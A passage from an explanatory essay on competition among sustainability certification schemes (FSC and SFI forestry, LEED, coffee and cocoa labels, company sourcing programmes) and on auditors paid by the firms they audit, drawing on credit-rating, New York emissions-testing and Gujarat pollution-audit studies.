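Some of FSC's rules cost companies little. In the US, for example, it asks them for a public anti-bribery policy and a public statement of long-term commitment to its principles, according to a current summary of its US standard (FSC US, 2026). FSC is also reconsidering one of its more ambitious protections, for large areas of forest that people have barely disturbed. It tested locally adapted rules for these areas in Brazil, Canada, Peru and the Republic of Congo. After a motion at the 2025 assembly, its staff proposed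 a new approach, saying the old one took too much work to repeat across many landscapes. The new approach may weaken the protection or simply make it easier to apply.

### The ratcheting-up argument

Some scholars expected competition to strengthen the weaker schemes. In *Governing Through Markets* (2004), Cashore, Auld and Newsom described schemes with no state power behind them, whose owners have to win the approval of companies and environmental groups. This gives owners a reason to copy whatever those audiences value in a rival scheme. Overdevest argued in a 2010 article that public comparisons caused much of the improvement. Campaigners and buyers compared the rulebooks, which put pressure on the owners of the weaker schemes to close the gaps. SFI's move from self-reporting to independent audits fits this account well.

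Other researchers who studied the same schemes saw either a race to the bottom or two standards diverging. Judge-Lord and colleagues suspected that the disagreement was partly about what "stringency" meant, so they separated three measures of it. Scope is the range of issues a standard addresses. Prescriptiveness is the share of those issues on which it sets mandatory requirements. Performance level is how demanding each requirement is. For streams, a standard might merely mention them (scope), require an unlogged strip along the bank (prescriptiveness), or require a strip of a given width (performance level).

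They applied these measures to 48 social and environmental issues taken from a report for the US Green Building Council. Neither scheme's scope changed much between 2008 and 2016, and by the end the two covered a very similar range of issues. Both became more prescriptive, but FSC did so by more, which widened the gap between them. Judge-Lord and colleagues call this pattern "upwardly divergent". FSC's US standard added many requirements that the earlier national template had lacked, while SFI made a series of smaller revisions.

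Performance levels were harder to add up because a stream buffer and a consultation with an Indigenous community have no common unit. Judge-Lord and colleagues found that FSC's new requirements were more likely to cost companies money. Many of SFI's may have benefited them. A rule requiring loggers to attend training, for example, could improve the whole industry's reputation and skills at little cost to any one firm.

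These findings count against a race to the bottom in the written rules, at least in the US during those eight years. They also count against the simplest version of ratcheting up, in which the weaker scheme catches up with the stronger. SFI's rulebook had nearly the same headings as FSC's, but SFI required less under many of them, so a buyer who compared only the headings would have thought the schemes more alike than they were.

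It is less clear how much of the rise was due to competition. For instance, both schemes began to regulate carbon emissions in 2010, but Judge-Lord and colleagues could not tell whether one was reacting to the other or both to outside events. No one can observe how the standards would have changed if FSC had had no rival. The study also starts in 2008, after SFI had adopted independent audits, so it may miss the period when pressure from FSC mattered most. It covers only written requirements, so it would not detect whether SFI's auditors became stricter or FSC's more lenient.

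### The dispute over LEED

Builders buy a great deal of wood, and many want a rating under LEED, the US Green Building Council's system for scoring the environmental quality of buildings. From LEED's first version in 2000, the Council used FSC as its only benchmark for sustainable wood, according to Architect's *The Dispute Over Sustainable Wood*. A project could earn a point if half its spending on wood went to FSC-certified products. Wood certified under SFI, the less strict standard, earned nothing under this credit.

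The timber industry fought back partly through state governments. Sierra Club's *Has Big Timber Finally Brought USGBC to Heel?*, a campaign group's account, describes state rules that in effect barred LEED from public construction projects by allowing only rating systems that treated all forest schemes as equivalent. The Council's members still kept FSC as the only recognised scheme when they approved LEED v4 in 2013. Forestry associations appealed, arguing that the credit discriminated against wood from most certified US forests.

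In April 2016 the Council opened another route, a pilot credit called Legal Wood. It required all of a project's wood to come from legal sources and 70% from "responsible" ones, with the remainder from certified sources, according to CDRecycler's *Green Building Council allows SFI wood in green building*. Wood with SFI's fibre-sourcing certificate, which covers how a mill buys its wood, counted as legal and responsible. Wood with an SFI chain-of-custody certificate counted as legal, responsible and certified. SFI welcomed the decision. FSC's US office had strong concerns about the pilot but supported checks on legality, according to FSC US's *Legal Wood in LEED* (2016).

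Trade groups declared victory, but Green Building Law Update's *What the LEED Pilot for Wood Is and What It Is Not* (2016) pointed out that the original credit had not changed. It still required FSC certification or an equivalent approved by the Council, which had approved none. The article also noted that only 1,677 new-construction projects under LEED 2009 had ever earned the credit. Most builders had decided that the point wasn't worth the trouble. For most timber companies, then, the value of getting past the gatekeeper (*g* in the earlier worked example) was small. The symbolic value of recognition was evidently larger, since the industry fought hard for it.

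PEFC-certified wood can earn credits under LEED v5, the latest version, according to PEFC (2026). FSC has therefore lost the exclusive position it held in LEED's early versions.

SFI's rules became more prescriptive during years when LEED excluded it, as one would expect if the prospect of recognition gave SFI's owner a reason to improve them. But the Council eventually admitted SFI wood through a test of legality and responsible sourcing, not because it had found SFI equivalent to FSC. The pilot may still have had some merit, because the Council was using it to test whether to require every LEED building to verify that its wood was legal. A modest rule for all buildings could affect more wood than a strict credit that most builders ignored, much as a lax label in Fischer and Lyon's model can sometimes do more good than harm.

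The dispute also shows that firms can pressure a gatekeeper that excludes them. Builders and public agencies use LEED by choice, so state governments could threaten its business by switching to other rating systems.

### What happened in the forests

Certified forests may have a good record only because of the kind of owner who seeks a certificate, as with HITRUST's breach figures. A credible study therefore has to separate the effect of certification from differences between owners.

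Blackman and colleagues tried to do this in Mexico. They combined certification records, logging permits and satellite images that showed forest loss in squares 30 metres wide. Their data covered 64 forests that FSC certified at some point and 2,946 that it never did, from 2001 to 2012. For each certified forest, they looked for the four uncertified ones in the same region that most resembled it in features such as size, terrain and distance from a city. The resulting sample had 205 forests. They then measured how clearing in each forest changed while it was certified, allowing for changes that affected all the forests in a given year. Comparing each forest with itself over time removes the influence of lasting traits that satellite images don't show, such as a skilled manager.

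An earlier version of Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter (2018) found that certification had no statistically significant effect on deforestation in Mexico. The forests lost an average of about 0.11% of their area a year. The estimated rate was 0.02 to 0.04 percentage points higher in certified years, an increase of 18% to 33%, but differences of that size could easily be due to chance. The result was the same for northern and southern Mexico separately, and for only those forests where loggers select individual trees. The published version reached the same conclusion.

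In the matched sample, the estimate and its standard error were both about 0.03 percentage points, so the data are also consistent with a fall in clearing of roughly a quarter. There was also little clearing to prevent, because early efforts to promote FSC in Mexico had focused on forests that were already well managed. The market reward may not have been large either. At least 100 Mexican forests had obtained certificates since 1996, but only 48 still held one when the study came out.

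Audit records from Mexico help to explain the result. Blackman, Raimondi and Cubbage (2014), in *Does Forest Certification in Developing Countries Have Environmental Benefits?*, analysed 1,162 corrections that auditors had requested at 35 FSC forests. Most concerned minor procedural matters, and social, economic and legal issues came up more often than environmental changes on the ground, so the corrections would seldom have saved many trees. Other researchers studied such requests across 21 countries and found that most called for substantive changes, so Mexico may not be typical.

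Results elsewhere were more favourable on some measures. *Social and Environmental Impacts of Forest Management Certification in Indonesia* (Miteva and colleagues, 2015) used a similar matched comparison over time in Kalimantan, the Indonesian part of Borneo. FSC certification reduced deforestation but increased the number of small gaps in the forest, a sign of selective logging. Villages in certified concessions also had less air pollution, respiratory illness and malnutrition than villages in uncertified ones. *FSC-certified forest management benefits large mammals compared to non-FSC* reports gains in tropical Africa for animals that hunters often target. Certified companies close old logging roads, ban the transport of wild meat and pay for ranger patrols. Satellite images of tree cover would not show most of those benefits.

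A Swedish study by Nordén and colleagues, which Blackman and colleagues summarise, is more relevant to the rivalry because it covered both FSC and PEFC. Neither certification reduced violations of the rules that protect Sweden's most valuable habitats. The study used data from a single point in time, so hidden differences between owners could have affected the result. The evidence on SFI itself is weaker. Hagan and colleagues found in 2005 that US landowners certified by either SFI or FSC had stronger biodiversity practices than uncertified ones, but they did not account for the possibility that the certified owners were already more careful before certification.

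Country-level studies have not settled whether certification reduces forest loss. In *Forest loss persists despite certification and protection*, Taylor, Evans and Lindenmayer found no evidence that countries with more FSC or PEFC forest lost less tree cover between 2013 and 2023, though they accept that certification may still have prevented larger losses. FSC's annual report highlights a study of 70 countries by Boubacar and Sissoko that found a positive effect on forest cover, strongest in lower-middle-income countries. National figures are an imprecise test because farming or fire outside the certified area can outweigh any effect inside it.

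Competition between FSC and SFI probably helped raise the written rules, though it did not bring SFI up to FSC's level. There is much less reason to think it improved forestry itself. Certification has changed practice in some places, but none of these studies tested whether forests fared better after either scheme tightened its standard, or whether they would have fared worse if FSC had faced no rival.

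## Coffee and cocoa labels and company-owned programmes

More labels compete in coffee than in forestry, and some of the largest buyers now run their own programmes. Luna and Trottier-Michaud (2026), in *Coffee and Sustainability*, estimate that between 24% and 42% of the world's coffee met a voluntary standard in 2023. The range is wide because the same coffee can be counted under two or three labels. Growers sold only about half of the certified crop as certified and the rest as ordinary coffee, so they are in a weak position to ask for a higher price for certified coffee.

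### How five labels came to share a market

The main independent labels began with different aims. Organic rules forbid synthetic fertilisers and pesticides. Fairtrade, which dates from 1988, guarantees farmers' cooperatives a minimum price and adds a premium for the cooperative to spend. The Rainforest Alliance began in 1987 as a conservation group. A Guatemalan grower and a Dutch roaster started UTZ in the late 1990s to offer supermarkets traceable coffee from well-run farms, without a minimum price. The Common Code for the Coffee Community (4C) followed in 2004 as an entry-level standard for ordinary coffee. *National contexts matter* (Manning, Boons and colleagues, 2012) traces some of the differences between Fairtrade, UTZ and 4C to institutions and market opportunities in the countries where the coffee is consumed.

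Reinecke, Manning and Von Hagen (2012), in *The Emergence of a Standards Market*, asked why these labels grew more alike but never merged. They found that owners converged on the "rules of the game", a shared idea of what a sustainability standard should look like. An owner that ignored these rules would have struggled to be taken seriously. Within them, each owner kept some attributes of its own, such as Fairtrade's minimum price or organic's ban on synthetic chemicals, which gave its supporters a reason to stay.

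Some of these distinctive attributes are among the most expensive. A roaster that moved from Fairtrade to UTZ no longer had to pay a minimum price but still had a recognised label on the packet. When standards converge on the same general form, it can therefore become easier to switch to a cheaper one. The similar headings in SFI's and FSC's rulebooks created the same risk.

### A split and a merger

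Fairtrade International certified coffee only from organisations of small farmers. Its American member, Fair Trade USA, wanted to certify large estates and small farmers outside cooperatives as well, and left at the end of 2011 to do so. It argued that hired workers on estates were often as poor as cooperative members and had no access to the label. Many cooperatives objected that estates had lower costs and would take their customers.

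After the split, Fair Trade USA loosened the rule on who could apply but kept a minimum price and a premium. Its standard later ranked among the three strongest in an index of coffee standards, alongside UTZ and the Rainforest Alliance. But for cooperatives, the exclusion of estates had been one of the most valuable parts of the Fairtrade label, and an index of rules for farms would hardly reflect its loss. Small producers in Latin America had separate disputes with Fairtrade's governing network. They launched their own label, the Small Producers' Symbol, to regain control over what fair trade meant, according to *Competing Logics in the Further Standardization of Fair Trade*.

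UTZ and the Rainforest Alliance merged in January 2018 under the Rainforest Alliance name, and farms moved to a joint standard from mid-2021. The new standard requires buyers to pay farmers more than the market price, though for coffee the amount is negotiable. It expects farms to look for cases of child labour and deal with them, and a farm doesn't automatically lose its certificate when an auditor finds one. The Rainforest Alliance chose this approach because, it said, a flat ban encourages farms to hide children from auditors.

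The joint standard also sets no minimum number of shade trees for a farm to join, but requires the farm to keep improving until shade covers at least 15% of it (Wätzold, Cooke and colleagues, 2025, *Voluntary Sustainability Standards and Socioeconomic and Ecological Outcomes*). A standard of this kind is easier to enter and becomes more demanding later, so its stringency depends heavily on whether auditors enforce the later steps. It is hard to tell from the standard's text alone whether the merger weakened or strengthened the requirements.

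### Which standards gained volume

Dietz, Auffenberg and colleagues (2018) built the index that ranked Fair Trade USA so highly, in *The Voluntary Coffee Standard Index (VOCSI)*. They listed 92 topics that a coffee standard might regulate, covering environmental, social and economic matters and enforcement. They scored how strictly each scheme's own documents dealt with each topic, from zero to three. Seventeen coffee experts assigned further points. The companies' own programmes, Nespresso AAA and Starbucks C.A.F.E. Practices, were relatively weak on this index, as was 4C.

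About 60% of certified coffee fell under standards at the lower end of the index and about 34% under standards at the higher end. The research team called this a "relative race to the bottom" in a policy brief quoted in Daily Coffee News' *Ranking Certifications* (2018). That phrase overstates the figures, which describe one moment and cannot show that coffee moved from strict standards to lax ones, or that any standard's owner relaxed its rules to win clients. A low score also does not always mean a standard is lax, because the index marks organic standards down for covering few topics, although their rule on chemicals is very strict.

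The evidence from more recent volumes is mixed. Between 2019 and 2023, according to Luna and Trottier-Michaud, 4C grew by 3.3% a year to 1.83 million tonnes while Fairtrade shrank by 8.5% a year to 0.58 million, as one would expect if buyers were choosing the less demanding label. But the Rainforest Alliance held steady at 1.78 million tonnes, and organic coffee, which is hard to grow and usually costs more, rose by 9.2% a year to 0.53 million.

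### What certified farmers did differently

The same research group studied whether stricter rules changed anything on farms. *The Impact of VSS on Sustainable Coffee Production in Latin America* (Dietz, Grabs and colleagues, 2020) covers 1,904 small farmers in Honduras, Colombia and Costa Rica. Of the 659 in Honduras, 259 had no certificate, 135 had 4C certification, 94 UTZ, 76 Rainforest Alliance, 48 Fairtrade, and 47 both Fairtrade and organic. The researchers matched certified farmers with uncertified ones of similar age, education and farm size, then compared them on 38 indicators, such as the price received, the use of protective equipment and whether shade covered more than a quarter of the farm.

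Across the three countries, 63% of the comparisons showed no significant difference. Certified farmers did better in about a quarter of them and worse in about a tenth. Results differed widely between labels. Farmers with both Fairtrade and organic certificates did better on 61% of indicators, and those with Rainforest Alliance certificates did better on 55%. Farmers with Fairtrade alone did better on 26% and worse on 18%. There was no significant difference on 80% of indicators for 4C and 76% for UTZ. All the UTZ and Fairtrade/organic farmers were in Honduras, but some of the other figures include farmers elsewhere.

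The Rainforest Alliance began as a conservation group, but it did well on social and economic indicators and badly on environmental ones, some of which were worse than among uncertified farmers. UTZ had one of the strictest rulebooks in the index but almost no measurable effect. Dietz and colleagues attribute this to what they call the mainstreaming paradox. A young scheme certifies farms that already nearly comply. As it grows, it reaches farms that need more training and equipment, while the money available for each farm tends to fall. The average UTZ group in Honduras had 800 farmers, too many for each to get much individual help.

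Two further results support this explanation. Dietz, Grabs and Chong (2021) analysed the Honduran farmers separately in *Mainstreamed voluntary sustainability standards and their effectiveness*. Better practice was associated with higher prices at the farm, and with strict rules when farmers knew them, according to a summary by TRANS SUSTAIN, the team's research project. *Additionality and Implementation Gaps in Voluntary Sustainability Standards* (Dietz and Grabs, 2022) reports that competition between standards had pushed premiums down. Some Rainforest Alliance and 4C groups dropped out of their schemes because the farmers saw that they could earn about as much without following the rules.

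Competition can weaken a scheme without anyone changing its rules or bribing an auditor. It can reduce what buyers pay for compliance, and farmers then comply less.

The evidence is limited because matching cannot remove every difference between farmers who join a scheme and those who don't, and the surveys relied largely on farmers' own answers. Counting significant indicators also gives a slightly higher price the same weight as the end of child labour. Small samples usually make effects harder to detect, but the smallest group, with 47 farmers, showed the most improvement, so sample size is unlikely to explain why 4C and UTZ did so poorly.

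### Buyers that wrote their own programmes

Independent certification is expensive, so companies set up schemes that they could fit to their own supply chains. These schemes usually provide second-party assurance, meaning that the buyer or another company in the supply chain runs the scheme. Outside auditors may still visit the farms, but no independent body oversees those auditors.

Starbucks launched C.A.F.E. Practices in 2004. It owns the rules, and independent auditors do some of the checking. Farms have to meet minimum requirements and earn points for the rest. Unlike Fairtrade, the programme has no guaranteed minimum price, and the size of any premium depends on the points scored. Shade trees earn points, but farms don't have to reach the 15% cover in the Rainforest Alliance's standard. Starbucks presents the programme as open to farms of every size, unlike Fairtrade, and reports that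 the programme covers 99.75% of the company's coffee.

Mondelez, which owns Cadbury, started its cocoa programme, Cocoa Life, in 2012. In 2016 it announced that Cadbury chocolate in Britain and Ireland would move from Fairtrade certification to Cocoa Life. Mondelez writes the programme's rules and pays outside firms to check compliance, including FLOCERT, Fairtrade's own certifier. Cocoa farmers lost Fairtrade's guarantee of a minimum price and a fixed premium per tonne. Mondelez said they would receive at least as much per tonne as before, and that the programme would reach more farmers and cover more of its chocolate. Fairtrade accepted a role as partner, and its name moved to the back of the packet. A minimum price costs a buyer nothing while the market price is above it, so its loss may go unnoticed until prices fall.

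Sainsbury's, a British supermarket chain, went further in 2017 when it replaced the Fairtrade mark on its own-brand tea with the words "Fairly Traded". The company set its own standard and decided, in place of Fairtrade, what counted as compliance. It promised growers the same minimum price and premium, plus long-term support and advice on matters such as climate change. Fairtrade growers vote on how to spend their premium, but under the new scheme they had to apply to a foundation run by Sainsbury's for the money. Sainsbury's argued that this would direct the money to where it did the most good. The Fairtrade Foundation refused to take part, and growers' representatives in Africa objected to losing control. The new name was also similar enough to "Fairtrade" that shoppers could miss the change.

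In all three cases the company might pay as much as an independent label would require, or more, but farmers lose a promise that an outside body can hold the company to. The company can change its programme without anyone's approval when its budget tightens. On the other hand, it doesn't have to keep its rules lenient to attract fee-paying clients, as some scheme owners do. Like a software marketplace, it controls access to a market, so its farmers cannot shop around for a scheme. The company does the forum shopping when it chooses which scheme will support its claim to shoppers.

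### Testing a company programme against independent labels

In a rare comparison of C.A.F.E. Practices with independent certificates, Wätzold and colleagues surveyed about 840 coffee-growing households in Rwanda in each of three years, for a total of 2,492 observations. Some households sold to washing stations (the plants that process freshly picked coffee) with C.A.F.E. Practices certification, some to stations with an independent certificate, and some to stations with both or neither. The table shows the estimated difference that each type of certificate made, after adjusting for household and station characteristics. Asterisks mark estimates significant at the 5% level.

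| Outcome | Average without a certificate | C.A.F.E. Practices | Independent certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per kilogram (Rwandan francs) | 547 | +3 | +30* |
| Profit per 100 square metres (Rwandan francs) | 28,922 | +2,804 | +3,985* |
| Yield per tree (kilograms) | 2.12 | +0.16 | +0.21* |
| Shade trees per 100 square metres | 1.55 | +0.50 | +0.75 |

The price result is the clearest. Independent certification was associated with prices about 5% higher, while the company programme, C.A.F.E. Practices, was associated with almost no increase. This fits the schemes' rules, since some independent labels require buyers to pay a premium and C.A.F.E. Practices does not. The gap in profit is much less certain because the estimate for C.A.F.E. Practices is imprecise. Farmers whose stations had been in that programme for nine or ten years had significantly higher profits, but not significantly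 higher prices.

Neither kind of certificate had a significant average effect on shade trees, or on the insects, birds and other animals the researchers tried to measure. Shade trees became slightly denser the longer a farm held an independent certificate, though the statistical support was weak. The researchers suggest that environmental requirements may be too low, especially in company programmes.

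Wätzold and colleagues do not claim that certification caused these differences, because they had no data from before the stations joined. Only five of the original 39 stations had C.A.F.E. Practices alone, so its effect is hard to isolate. They also found that farmers typically did not know whether they were certified. If strict rules work mainly when farmers know about them, as in Honduras, this lack of awareness may help explain the weak environmental results for both kinds of scheme.

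Joining a second programme may not help certified farmers much. TRANS SUSTAIN studied more than 600 households in two Colombian cooperatives that already had Fairtrade certification. Adding Nespresso AAA, C.A.F.E. Practices or 4C made very little difference to their finances.

### A shared baseline for coffee schemes

There are so many labels and company programmes that "sustainably sourced" coffee can mean different things from one roaster to another. The Global Coffee Platform, an industry association that grew out of 4C in 2016, tries to set a minimum standard for the phrase. It publishes a reference code of twelve principles, covering subjects from working conditions to pest control, and judges whether other schemes are equivalent to it. The International Trade Centre, an agency of the UN and the World Trade Organization, carries out the assessments.

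The Global Coffee Platform's *Equivalence Mechanism* (2023) requires a scheme to prohibit forced labour, the worst forms of child labour, deforestation and the use of banned pesticides, not just advise against them. The scheme must also cover the other baseline practices, so one focused on the environment must still include protections for workers. It may give farms up to three years to reach those other practices under a plan, if it monitors their progress. It must also meet 27 criteria for how it operates, including how it handles complaints and conflicts of interest. Schemes may demand more than the code requires.

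Recognition by the Global Coffee Platform allows roasters to count a scheme's coffee in the platform's annual report on sustainable purchases. In March 2023 the platform recognised the first five schemes under its current rules, all run by trading companies. *GCP Equivalence Mechanism* now lists 33. Four are independent (4C, Fairtrade International, Fair Trade USA and the Rainforest Alliance), and companies in the supply chain run most of the other 29. C.A.F.E. Practices was recognised under an earlier version of the rules but is not on the current list, which may only mean that Starbucks did not apply.

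The baseline arguably works as a floor. Before it existed, outsiders had little reason to compare a trading company's private scheme with anything. The assessment shows the owner where its scheme falls short, and the platform tightened its criteria in 2022. The three-year plans are a concession, but a stricter entry test might exclude the farmers who most need help. Standards have spread mainly through larger commercial farms. Latin America has 17% of certified coffee farmers and 78% of certified volume, while Africa has 75% of the farmers and 13% of the volume, according to FoodNavigator's *Are global coffee sustainability strategies falling short?* (2026).

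The same baseline gives a roaster little reason to pay for more than the minimum. If its public target is 100% sustainable coffee, a tonne from a trader's recognised scheme counts as much as a Fairtrade tonne and probably costs less. CBI's *Entering the European market for multi-certified coffee*, a guide from a Dutch agency that helps exporters, says a standard may be an "easy and cheap way" for buyers to meet their core criteria, and that buyers with this aim probably need only one. Shoppers see only the roaster's claim, although the platform lists independent and company-run schemes separately and tells roasters to treat recognition as a starting point for their own checks.

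Purchasing has moved in the predicted direction. Ten of the largest roasters bought 63% of their coffee under a voluntary standard or a company programme in 2024, up from 39% in 2020. Luna and Trottier-Michaud attribute part of the increase to company-owned programmes, but warn that the figures are largely self-reported and that companies define responsible sourcing differently. Some of this coffee may previously have had no certificate, in which case a modest scheme was an improvement, but some may have come from farms that used to sell under Fairtrade or another independent label. The totals don't separate these cases, so they don't show whether the baseline has mostly raised standards at the bottom of the market or drawn buyers away from stricter labels.

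The platform is reviewing its code and its equivalence rules in 2026. It could make the question easier to answer by asking roasters to report, for each scheme, how much coffee they bought, how much above the market price they paid the farmer, and which certificate the farm held before.

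## Auditors paid by the firms they audit

Under the issuer-pays arrangement, a client can usually hire a different auditor next time, whether that client is Tallis, a landowner seeking FSC's label or a software company buying a SOC 2 security report. Auditors who want to keep clients therefore have a reason to check less and to be more lenient about the problems they find.

The risk of losing future profits might keep an auditor honest, but this incentive weakens if competition reduces those profits. In an invented example, an auditor saves 3 by skipping some of the tests on Tallis's agent and earns 2 from the repeat business that a clean report brings, so it gains 5 by being lenient. There is a one-in-ten chance that someone finds out, in which case the auditor loses all its future profits from the scheme, worth 80. The expected loss is 8, so the auditor does better by being honest. If new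 auditors enter the market and halve those future profits to 40, the expected loss falls to 4, which is less than the gain from being lenient.

### Credit ratings as Fitch gained market share

A credit rating grades how likely a borrower is to repay, from AAA at the top to D for default. Rating agencies originally charged investors, but by the early 1970s most charged the borrowers instead, around the time cheap photocopying let investors share ratings without paying.

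Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) dominated the credit rating business until a third agency, Fitch, expanded. In the median industry, Fitch's share of bond ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007, but it grew faster in some industries than in others. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, used these differences to test whether the two older agencies changed their ratings when they faced more competition. Using data from 1995 to 2006, they compared each industry with itself over time and allowed for changes that affected all industries in a given year.

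The older agencies' ratings rose with Fitch's market share. When that share was 14 percentage points higher, about one firm in five had a rating one step better, such as A instead of A−. After Becker and Milbourn controlled for each firm's finances and lasting traits, the estimate fell to about one firm in nine and was only weakly significant. The effect was larger for heavily indebted firms, which gain the most from a good rating.

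Higher ratings might do little harm if every investor adjusted for them, so Becker and Milbourn also tested how informative the ratings were. The link between a bond's rating and the interest rate investors demanded was about a third weaker where Fitch's share was high than where it was low. Ratings also predicted default less well when Fitch's share was high. In one version of the analysis, firms rated below investment grade, a common cutoff for cautious investors, were 7.7 times as likely as higher-rated firms to default within three years when Fitch's share was low, but 2.2 times as likely when it was high.

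Becker and Milbourn think these results probably arose because competition reduced the future profits an agency could earn from a good reputation. The older agencies then had less reason to protect their reputations, like the auditor whose future profits fell from 80 to 40. Forum shopping probably does not explain the results, because Moody's and S&P rate almost all corporate bonds sold publicly in the US, whether or not the issuer pays. A firm therefore cannot avoid a low rating from them by going to Fitch.

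The counter-argument is that reputation is worth more to an agency than any one client's fee, because an agency that investors didn't trust would have little to sell. An earlier study by Covitz and Harrison found that concern for reputation outweighed conflicts of interest at Moody's and S&P between 1997 and 2002. Becker and Milbourn point out that Fitch was only beginning to expand then, and conclude that reputation works best when competition is modest. The head of Moody's suggested in a 2007 memorandum that competition might penalise quality, according to *Looking at Credit-Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* (2014). Moody's stood to lose business to new rivals, however.

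Fitch did not enter industries at random, so another feature of those industries may have affected both its share and the ratings. Becker and Milbourn found no sign that Fitch grew faster where borrowing or profits were rising. The older agencies also gave slightly lower ratings to the particular bonds Fitch rated, which would tend to hide the effect. Even so, the result is open to dispute, and *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) retested it with its own correction for Fitch's non-random entry. Becker and Milbourn also left out mortgage-backed securities, so their study is weak evidence about the rating failures before the 2008 financial crisis.

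Competition does not always make ratings worse. Becker and Milbourn cite a study in which the arrival of a second agency improved ratings of insurers, and another in which competition had good effects among stock analysts. Investors pay those analysts indirectly, and their short-term forecasts soon prove right or wrong. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* found that in ratings of government debt, the smaller agency DBRS was relatively lenient as it tried to gain market share, but regulatory pressure weakened any tendency to inflate ratings. Auditors of AI agents resemble bond raters more than stock analysts, because the vendor pays them and a rare failure may not appear for a long time.

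### Emissions tests in New York

Car inspections involve thousands of small firms instead of three large ones. New York State licenses private garages to test emissions and fixes the price, which was about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere during the period studied. Garages earn far more from servicing and repairs. Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year, so a garage could lose valuable work by failing a car. An audit firm that also sells consulting to its clients has a similar incentive to pass them.

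*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined whether garages with more competitors were more lenient. It analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010 and counted each garage's rivals within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks. It controlled for each car's age, mileage and model, and for area and year.

Each extra rival raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points. Because only 7% of cars failed, that amounts to roughly one extra pass for every 80 failures. The first rival had about three times as much effect. Bennett and colleagues estimate that local competition led to at least 39,000 extra passes over the four years, or about 2% of all failures.

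Several comparisons suggest that garages were trying to keep customers. Pass rates did not rise with the number of nearby garages at those that tested only their own fleets, such as police departments and utilities. Nor did they rise for luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch garages. With each additional rival nearby, pass rates rose about four times as much at new garages as at established ones. But new garages were stricter to begin with, and on these estimates they were more lenient than established ones only when they had at least five rivals nearby.

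Car inspections suggest that a test that is harder to manipulate can remain strict even when the testers compete. A common trick is for a mechanic to erase the fault codes stored in a car's computer, but this also resets internal checks that the car completes only after more driving. Inspectors could accept two incomplete checks on cars from 1996 to 2000 but only one on newer cars, so the trick was harder to use on the newer cars. Each extra rival raised the pass rate by 0.25 percentage points for the older cars, while competition had almost no effect for the newer ones.

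Raising the pass mark may achieve less than expected. Pierce and Snyder's *Discretion and manipulation by experts* found that when a state tightened its vehicle emissions limits, more than half the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed as soon as the change took effect.

Bennett and colleagues observed pass rates rather than fraud itself, and acknowledge that they cannot prove cause and effect because garages choose where to open. In 2010 the state audited each of these garages at least once, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109, so the threat of punishment evidently did not remove the incentive.

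### A trial of different rules for auditors in Gujarat

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a remedy, which neither of the studies above did. They worked with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, many of the state's most polluting plants had been required to submit a yearly audit. The plants chose and paid their auditors, who visited three times a year to measure water and air pollution.

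The system had safeguards on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, could strike off auditors who filed false reports, and barred audit firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. Yet plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, though a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At those prices, many auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

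The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. About half stayed under the old system. For the rest, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work.
- Staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
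- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the repeat checks. The more accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end, the same colleges repeated readings at some plants under the old system, so the researchers could measure honesty in both groups. The first two rows of the table cover airborne particles, and the last row covers all the main pollutants.

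| Measure | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings between 75% and 100% of the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Excess of readings reported as within the limit, compared with repeat checks | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles, while repeat checks found that 59% did. Many auditors seem to have invented figures just low enough to pass. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, although a suspicious cluster of readings just under the limit remained. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest firms.

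Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants under the old system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was not statistically significant. A few very dirty plants under the old system accounted for part of the reduction. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, it shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

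The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made almost all the cuts. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in over 70% of cases when its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases when pollution was less than one and a half times the limit. Honest auditing thus changed behaviour mainly where it was likely to lead to a serious penalty.

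### What the experiment shows about each part

Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each part of the package separately, so each plant got either the whole package or none of it. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the package worked in Gujarat over two years, but much weaker evidence about which parts were necessary.

Of the new system's parts, the accuracy bonus has the strongest evidence of an effect of its own. Reported pollution at plants under the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began, after falling during the previous year. This timing is consistent with an effect of the bonus, although something else could have changed at the same time. The evidence for repeat checks is tentative. Audit firms became more accurate at plants under the old system, where they had not previously expected checks, after recently having a client's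 readings repeated.

The experiment did not estimate the effects of random assignment and central payment separately, so the case for each rests on reasoning. In the earlier example, after new auditors have entered, an auditor gains 5 from leniency and loses 4 on average. Random assignment removes the 2 that came from pleasing Tallis, which cuts the gain to 3 and makes honesty more profitable again. Repeat checks could achieve the same without random assignment if they doubled the chance of detection, raising the expected loss to 8. A higher fee gives an auditor more to lose, but without checks the auditor could keep the extra money or share it with the client. If the fee is too low, a randomly assigned auditor still can't afford the tests.

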